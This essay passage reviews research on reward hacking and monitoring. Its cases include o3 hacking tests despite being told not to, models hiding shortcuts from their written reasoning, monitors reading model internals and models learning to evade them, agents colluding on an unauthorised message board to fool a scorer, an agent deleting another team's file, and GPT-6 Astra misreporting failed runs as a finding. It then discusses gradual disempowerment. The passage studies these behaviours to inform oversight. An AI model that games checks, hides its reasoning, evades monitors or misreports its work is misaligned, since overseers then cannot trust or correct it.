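On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcuts did match the user's intention. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. Older systems could not have known whether their shortcuts matched what people intended. For example, an AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played.

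Knowing about the gap did little to stop o3. In another task, METR added instructions to the prompt, such as telling o3 not to cheat, and o3 still planned a hack in most of its 20 attempts. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR's human testers earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

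Hacking was also much more common when o3 could see how the scoring worked. It hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on a second set, where it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. A model inside an institution may never see how other people turn its figures into a published total.

### How the awareness develops

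Beigi and colleagues studied how a model comes to recognise such loopholes. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, using only the proxy score. That score climbed to 0.86, while the true score peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. Late in training, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

At intervals during training, they gave the model a solution and asked it whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole could explain any difference. The model saw none of the scores. It first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at explaining loopholes, all before hacking became frequent. Its answers also helped forecast how much it would hack later.

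However, one series of examples shows that a model can use a loophole before recognising it as one. At step 40 of training, the model submitted the object that is equal to anything and described it as a proper solution. At step 80, it submitted the same trick but was unsure whether it counted. At step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The code was much the same each time, so an observer could not have told from it alone whether the model recognised the loophole.

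A model can behave well and still know the loopholes in its score. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the true score, the model stopped hacking openly but could still explain the loopholes when asked. When they restored the proxy score, the model quickly started hacking again.

Some of the newest models rarely hack. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an earlier experiment with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from capability alone. METR warned in 2025 that if obvious hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully, because training might have taught models to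 hack in ways harder to detect.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text often reveals a hack. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o could detect hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, from its reasoning, and that this could work far better than checking only o3-mini's actions and answers. A developer might therefore want to penalise any reasoning that mentions a hack.

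*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's full safety report, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

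During training, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The model did not mention 11.2% of its hacks in its reasoning at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the totals for every 100 hacks at the start were as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
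|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone tracking hacking by the frequency of hacking-related terms would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

The penalty gave the model a reason to stop writing about shortcuts, but not to lose the information it used to find them. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. The model may well have known about many of the hacks it didn't mention, but it may have used others out of habit, like the Qwen model at step 40. Google's figures don't show which hacks were which. Google cites the run as an example of why it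 does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### The guarded diamond

If a model's statements are unreliable, researchers could try to read its knowledge from its internals. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is hard. They called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

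The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's equipment, and part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor models the theft in detail, it has the information that the diamond is gone, even though the video it predicts still shows a diamond.

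People could train a second program, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internals and answer whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where they were confident of the answer. A reporter could do well in that training by translating what the predictor represents, but it could do equally well by working out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | Translator's answer | Answer based on what a viewer would believe |
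|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the video shows it | Present | Present |
| The diamond goes and the video shows an empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| The diamond goes and the video shows a picture of it | Gone | Present |

Both reporters give the same answers in the first two cases. Their answers differ in the third, but people would label it "present" by mistake, so including it would reward the wrong reporter. The wrong reporter might also be easier to learn, particularly if the predictor represents the world in terms very different from ours.

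The example assumes that the predictor represents the theft. It needs to do so to predict well only if the theft affects something it has to predict, as the hospital's emergency admissions showed. The example also assumes that one model has all the relevant knowledge. If one system had recorded an open door and another a change in the stand's weight, an honest reporter attached to either might correctly answer that its system had no sign of a theft.

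Researchers have made faster progress on problems they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. These faults have public benchmarks, whereas Chen and colleagues list eliciting latent knowledge among the problems that are hard to supervise. Coding tests make part of that problem measurable, because the complete tests give the correct label for a solution that only appears to work.

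### Reading shortcuts from a model's internals

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect shortcuts while a model was writing code. They used prompts that encouraged shortcuts to collect 173,561 attempts at programming problems by an open model, Qwen3-8B. They labelled most of the attempts using another model, GPT-5.4, and the rest using simple rules. They counted a shortcut whether or not it worked, so an agent that deleted one test and then failed another was still labelled as taking a shortcut.

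Their best detector combined the model's internal activations with simple features of the finished code. Its average AUC was 0.997 on problems it had not seen in training. This means that, given one shortcut and one honest attempt at the same problem, the detector scores the shortcut higher 99.7% of the time.

AUC is not a false alarm rate, which depends on where someone sets the alarm. If the scores of shortcuts and honest attempts follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a false alarm rate of f catches a share of shortcuts equal to

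Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With an AUC of 0.997 and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would catch about 94% of shortcuts. In a sample of 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt, Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.9% were shortcuts. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would give roughly these results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
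|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Honest attempts | 99 | 9,811 | 9,910 |

More than half of the alarms would be false, even with an excellent detector. Someone can find out whether an alarm on a coding problem is false by reading the code and running more tests, but an alarm about a national statistic could take months to investigate.

The detector also finds shortcuts without showing that the model knows its score is wrong. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts involved editing them, so the activations may largely reflect test editing. A model that rewrote a test because it believed the test was faulty might produce similar activations.

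*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports less accurate detection. It fine-tuned models from three families on different amounts of hacking data and compared the monitor's results with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. For models trained on at least some hacking data, the monitor's F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. If the two kinds of error were equally common, an F1 of 0.76 would mean that the monitor missed 24% of the hacks and that 24% of its alarms were false.

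Beigi and colleagues came closer to measuring knowledge. They looked for directions in the model's activations associated with judging a solution correct, predicting that the tests would accept it, and finding a loophole. Removing these directions reduced hacking but left most of the model's coding ability intact. This is good evidence that the information affected the model's behaviour, rather than only being detectable in its activations.

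However, they found the directions using the model's answers to their questions, as graded by two other models, so their method may reveal only what the model would say if asked. They also recorded the activations while the model was assessing a finished solution, not while it was writing one. Finding awareness at that point doesn't show that the model would have thought about the loophole without being asked.

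*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) proposes a method for detecting hacks that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. The method calculates how training on each response would change the model, then groups responses that would change it in similar ways. An inspector labels only a few responses from each group, and the rest get the same label. This greatly reduces the checking, but the inspector still has to recognise a hack in the sample.

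### Training against a reading of the internals

Jiang and colleagues also made their detector's reading of the model's internals part of its reward, as a penalty during training. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate. This result is much better than Google's when it accidentally penalised the written reasoning.

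The effect can carry over to a similar task. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with a reward that depended partly on their activations, then tested them on chess puzzles with the solution in a file they were forbidden to open. These models looked at the file in at most 0.4% of attempts and still solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly.

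But models can also learn to evade a monitor of their internals. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training encouraged evasion, or in which disguised activity got past defences based on internal representations. An institution that trained its models against such a monitor would need another way to check whether fewer alarms meant less hacking.

### When models miss a flaw in their own work

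In other tests, models overlooked faults even when they had all the relevant facts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. One task was to run a small experiment on other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

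GPT-6 Astra had chosen the limit and could see the failed runs, so no other system had information it was missing. It would also have gained little by hiding such a mistake. Hong and colleagues did not examine its internals, so it might have represented the flaw without mentioning it, but the simpler explanation is that it never connected the limit to the failed runs.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. If an institution uses a model to review reports that the same model wrote, the model may therefore approve work that a person would send back.

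These results come from a different situation than o3's ten "no" answers, with which they seem to conflict. A model that exploits a loophole has usually been searching for a way to raise its score, and the search gives it information about what the scoring misses. GPT-6 Astra was not trying to exploit its own experiment, where the flaw arose by accident. The gaps in the five clinics' figures and in the flash crash also arose without any program looking for them. Reward hacking experiments therefore probably overstate how much models would know about accidental failures like these.

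### From one test to an economy

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario, partway between a coding test and an institution, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Free space increased, but the harm depended on what the other team needed. The agent could have known about the harm if it had checked who was using the file. Otherwise, an inspector might find only the file's size and the instruction to free up space.

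The same separation occurs on a much larger scale in an economy. Each model sees a few records, other organisations decide how to combine the figures, and no complete set of tests exists to run afterwards. Even a perfectly accurate reading of one model would give different results in each of the four states of knowledge.

| State of the gap | What the reading of one model would show | Hospital example |
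|---|---|---|
| Stated | The gap, which some model also reports | A model reports that 700 people left the list untreated |
| Unstated | The gap, if the inspector reads the right model | A model represents the 700 removals but leaves them out |
| Distributed only | One part of the evidence, but no gap | The model has only the number of operations |
| Not derivable | No gap, even after someone pools all the information | No model has data on the health of people who left |

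The last two results would look the same if nothing were wrong. The experiments on reward hacking mostly avoid this problem because they examine the model that took the shortcut.

Reading many models might help when knowledge is spread across them, if someone combines the results properly. A detector that gives only a yes or no would find nothing in any of the ten systems that each had one weak clue. An inspector could combine the clues only if the detector measured how strongly each system suspected a gap, which is much harder than telling a deleted test from an honest solution.

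Investigators have begun to examine large groups of interacting models, mainly by reading what the models write. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together through an unauthorised message board, partly to fool an automated scorer. The agents, which were supposed to be isolated, left more than 70,000 messages and files. The five clinics' schedulers would leave no such discussion, so an investigator would have to start from their separate records.

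## Whether AI advice would reach those who could act

An AI system's knowledge that a measure has failed is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman expected honest AI advisers to warn boards and governments, while Andrew Critch doubted that warnings would be enough. The dispute resumed in 2025, when Jan Kulveit, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and three co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments even if every AI system did what its operator wanted.

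AI advice can prevent this only if a model can identify the gap between the measure and reality, someone asks about it and believes the answer, and someone is able to act on it. People who disagree about whether advice would help often misunderstand each other because they are thinking of different steps.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people reasonably well because companies needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Duvenaud said in an 80,000 Hours interview about the paper that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

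A simple example shows how this incentive could weaken. Suppose a government collects 80 units of tax from wages, and spending 10 on schools raises that revenue by a quarter, or 20. If machines take over most work and wage taxes fall to 20, the same spending brings back only 5. The government would then lose money on schools, but it would still pay for them if it cared about children and not only about revenue.

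Culture has depended on people too, because ideas that ruined their believers tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. Machines that write, argue and talk to one another could keep harmful ideas in circulation without healthy human believers.

The three kinds of decline can reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on changing the law and public opinion. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to those voters.

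In this account, economic growth has been a fair proxy for human welfare because it has required educated, healthy and fairly free people. It would become a poor proxy once growth no longer required them, and the growth figures would not show the change.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly. Their suggested measures include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that AI produces, and how complex legislation has become. They admit that we have no outside reference point for judging how well a whole society serves its people.

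The share of decisions made by AI systems would at least not depend on whether people felt satisfied. But if AI systems make 90% of a company's decisions, its owners may have lost control, or they may have delegated to systems that do the work well. Knowing whether the owners could still reverse a decision would be more informative, but owners who never try provide little evidence of whether they could.

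### Asking where a structure leads

Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who tested models on chains of facts, made the main case for optimism in the online discussion of the paper. He expects people to train AI systems to give advice, ask them where different ways of running a company or a country would lead, and reject any that are predicted to leave humans with no power. Self-interest would be enough to motivate this, since shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their own power.

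This kind of question is easier to answer than whether a particular measure has failed. An adviser could foresee that the five clinics' counting rules will miss patients in transit without knowing how many have gone uncounted this week. To find that number, the clinics would still have to agree to share their records.

Krueger objected that consulting people would be too slow, because once software can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its managers to deliberate will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt replied that he hadn't meant advice as a substitute for letting AI systems run things. An owner could delegate every decision and still ask whether the arrangement was putting the owner's control at risk. Asking once a month would take almost no time, so competition alone is a weak reason to expect that nobody would ask.

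It matters more who decides what the adviser may answer. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models. Those companies could then adapt the models to different users' interests without anyone publishing the weights. This would make it harder for a single developer to control the advice everyone receives.

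### Whom the advisers would serve

Kulveit thinks Greenblatt overestimates how freely leaders act. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers mostly serve the institutions they nominally run, in return for status and money, and often sincerely believe in what they are doing. He expects many AI systems to be aligned with institutions too, rather than with the people in charge. A chief executive's AI adviser might then treat the company's growth as the goal, and the chief executive might never ask it to do otherwise.

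Kulveit cites the British tax authority as an example of power slipping away from its nominal holder. It collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their powers through revolt and the threat of it, and that Charles I was executed. The example shows that formal ownership can outlast real control, but it is poor evidence that the owner won't notice, because the kings knew what was happening.

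An AI may also warn people without giving them any usable help. Kulveit imagines a well-behaved AI telling a user that society is on course for disempowerment and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then declines to explain how to achieve this, because destabilising a government is illegal, and offers some mental health advice. Duvenaud similarly told 80,000 Hours that a government is unlikely to let citizens use AI systems that could organise effectively against it, so the public may get restricted versions. In both examples, the model has identified the problem.

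In a later post, Kulveit considered what would happen if everyone had a personal AI representative. For illustration, he assigned 60% of the power in today's world to individuals, 20% to corporations and 20% to states. Individuals would gain if they alone had representatives, but he sees no reason to expect that corporations and states would go without them.

If everyone has an AI representative, those who can pay for more computing will have better ones. A person who sues a large corporation today can hope to outwit it, because the corporation also relies on human brains. A cheap model would probably lose to the most expensive one available. The corporation's AI systems would also share one set of goals, while millions of personal representatives would have to agree before they could act together.

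One reader suggested a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative and unrestricted AI representatives are banned. This would remove the inequality in computing, but only a government that still wanted to protect its citizens would set it up or keep it going. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but people would also need something like a state committed to empowering them.

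### Whether people would believe the answer

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that only satisfies their preferences won't supply it. For example, religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI known for talking people out of their faith. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela, but either didn't ask them or didn't follow their advice.

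Byrnes's most useful example is the US restriction of COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. If an official had asked an AI whether to outlaw testing, it would presumably have advised against it. But junior officials were more likely to ask what the standard procedure was, and senior ones how to avoid embarrassment. An AI could have answered both questions accurately without mentioning that the policy was a disaster.

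A developer could build an AI that volunteers such warnings and gives more weight to what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes also considered this and was unsure which side of the argument was right. Such an AI would add wisdom of its own, but it would also steer people, which is a problem if the purpose was to keep them in control. People might also stop using it.

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes a similar failure in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds most versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment unconvincing, but tries to construct the best one he can. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for users, and most people choose systems that play down the long-term danger. Studies show that these systems reason less accurately about that danger, but their users dismiss the studies as attacks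 on their status and can point out that the systems are very reliable on anything people can check.

This could remove a gap from a model's answers but leave the knowledge of it intact, or it could remove the knowledge too. A model that learned to give soothing forecasts might still represent the danger internally, much as Google's model kept taking shortcuts that it no longer mentioned. But nobody can check a forecast about 2050 for decades, so training could also distort the model's internal forecast, and an inspector would have no correct answers to compare it with.

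*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 reply, asks whether a society whose judgment has already deteriorated could recognise the problem. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions are still healthy enough to correct themselves. If that assumption is wrong, people may struggle to recognise good advice long before AI systems run very much.

### Two teams, and only one keeps its humans in charge

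Krueger uses a simple model to argue that people could know exactly what is happening and still lose control. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B ask for the same, provided that they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power.

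Greenblatt questioned whether the condition would put team B at much of a disadvantage. If team B's AI is aligned, it can pursue power exactly as team A's does, keep its humans safe and let them decide later what to do with the winnings. Team B would then have almost a 50% chance of winning.

If alignment is not yet solved, team B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. After a one-month delay, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the chance of winning with humans still in control is 1/6, a third of the original 50%, but Greenblatt thinks of this as a one-time loss.

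The disagreement is largely about whether B loses power once or repeatedly. If the teams start equal and B loses 10% of its power once, it stays at 90% of A's level. If keeping humans in charge reduces B's power by 1% every week, B falls to 0.99⁵² of A's level, or about 59%, after a year and to about 7% after five years. Krueger expects repeated losses, partly because it is expensive to obtain good evidence that an AI system is safe, even if it is.

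Davidson doubts that the competition would be so ruthless. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and if alignment works they can have truthful advisers telling them where the race is heading. They also face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 5. If one round of racing ends cooperation for good, restraint pays when

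δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2,

where δ is how much each side values the next round relative to this one. Leaders who care at least half as much about the next round can therefore sustain an agreement. But in Krueger's model the weaker team is gone after a week, so it can't retaliate. Cooperation depends on whether one round of racing could bring a lasting victory, and on whether the other side would notice in time.

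Duvenaud puts more weight on cases where everyone sees the problem but nobody can fix it. He told 80,000 Hours that many people could see the First World War coming, and that companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone knows it happens. A co-author of the paper, commenting under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, confirmed that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve such collective problems in people's favour. However, Duvenaud has accepted the point, made by Greenblatt and others, that AI systems aligned with one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem themselves.

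Davidson thinks a few people keeping power is much more likely than everyone losing it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The AI advisers to those few people might know that prosperity figures no longer reflected most people's influence or welfare, but their owners would have little reason to publish this.

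### Which objections are about knowledge

Most objections to Greenblatt's argument are compatible with a model knowing that the measure has failed.

| Objection | Step that fails | Would a model know? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders serve their institutions (Kulveit) | Asking and acting | It could, and might never get the question |
| The public gets restricted AI systems (Duvenaud) | Acting | Yes |
| People ask the wrong questions or reject the answers (Byrnes) | Asking and believing | Usually |
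| Users prefer reassuring AI systems (Davidson) | Believing | Some would, but others might lose the ability |
| A team that keeps humans in charge loses (Krueger) | Acting | Yes, and its operators may know too |
| AI systems lack the relevant skills | Knowing | No |

A commenter trying to explain Kulveit's position raised the objection about skills. Companies train AI systems for work that pays, so the systems could become excellent at it but remain poor at understanding slow changes in a society. The harm might also take so long to appear that an AI system would seem perfectly aligned until then. The opposing view is that if AI systems as capable as people can't notice the problem, people can't either, so there is little point in worrying about it now.

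Epoch's tests give some support to the objection about skills, since recent models did well on benchmarks but struggled to pick out the key findings in real research. That weakness may not last, and it differs from the claim that the evidence is scattered so widely that no system has enough of it. The main arguments in the 2025 dispute don't depend on that claim and could all apply to an economy run by one model with access to every record.

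Better knowledge would still help, but the other steps would limit the gain. Suppose that knowing, asking, believing and acting each have an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the model were certain to know, that chance would rise to 0.8³, or about 51%.

A slow decline gives people more than one chance, which is why Davidson thinks they could respond to problems as they appear. If five attempts each had a 41% chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 93%. But they would not really be independent, because a minister who benefits from not asking this year will probably benefit next year too. People may also have less power to act each time.

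### When people's values change with the measure

So far the target has stayed fixed while the measure drifted away from it, but what people want may also change. Davidson argued that humans would keep control of culture as long as they had the money to choose what to consume. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what consumers want. If AI systems produce most culture, they could shape the preferences that are supposed to keep them in check.

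In Davidson's scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They come to think it is fine for an AI to spend resources on something pointless if that is what it wants, and they say they don't care what happens in 20 years. Duvenaud imagines a later stage where a family lives comfortably on an acre of land and the rest of society condemns them as decadent, because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual minds that many people find more deserving.

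A hypothetical town illustrates the effect on measurement. Its older residents rate their lives on convenience and time with family, each scored out of 100. In 2030 they give time with family a weight of 0.7 and convenience 0.3. By 2040, after a decade with AI companions, the weights have reversed.

| | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Time with family | 80 | 40 |
| Convenience | 50 | 90 |
| Quality of life by 2030 values | 71 | 55 |
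| Quality of life by 2040 values | 59 | 75 |

A survey of residents' satisfaction would show a modest improvement, from 71 in 2030 to 75 in 2040. Life would have become much worse by the values of 2030 and much better by those of 2040. A model with every figure in the table could report both results, but it could not determine whether the survey had failed until someone decided whose values counted. Until then, none of the four states of knowledge applies, because they all assume an agreed target.

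People sometimes change their values for good reasons, so preserving those of 2030 forever would be a poor rule. Duvenaud warned against assuming that later values will be better just because ours seem better than those of the past. Anyone who measures moral progress by closeness to their own views will conclude that history has progressed toward those views. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if there are objective moral facts, a society that froze its values could be preserving mistakes, as it would have if it had frozen its science in the year 1000. Duvenaud answered that competition selects for growth, so we have no reason to expect it to lead to those facts.

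He would accept AI systems running almost everything if people, on reflection, approved of the results. But the people approving in 2040 would be those whose values had changed, much as Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. The residents' approval would mean more if they had tried both ways of living and preferred the new one than if the company selling the companions had also supplied most of what they watched and read.

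People could also record what they want now, but Duvenaud thinks most of us have had little practice at forming preferences about the distant future. Someone who says it doesn't matter whether humans or robots run the Earth in a thousand years may find that it matters a great deal when asked on which day their own descendants should be replaced.
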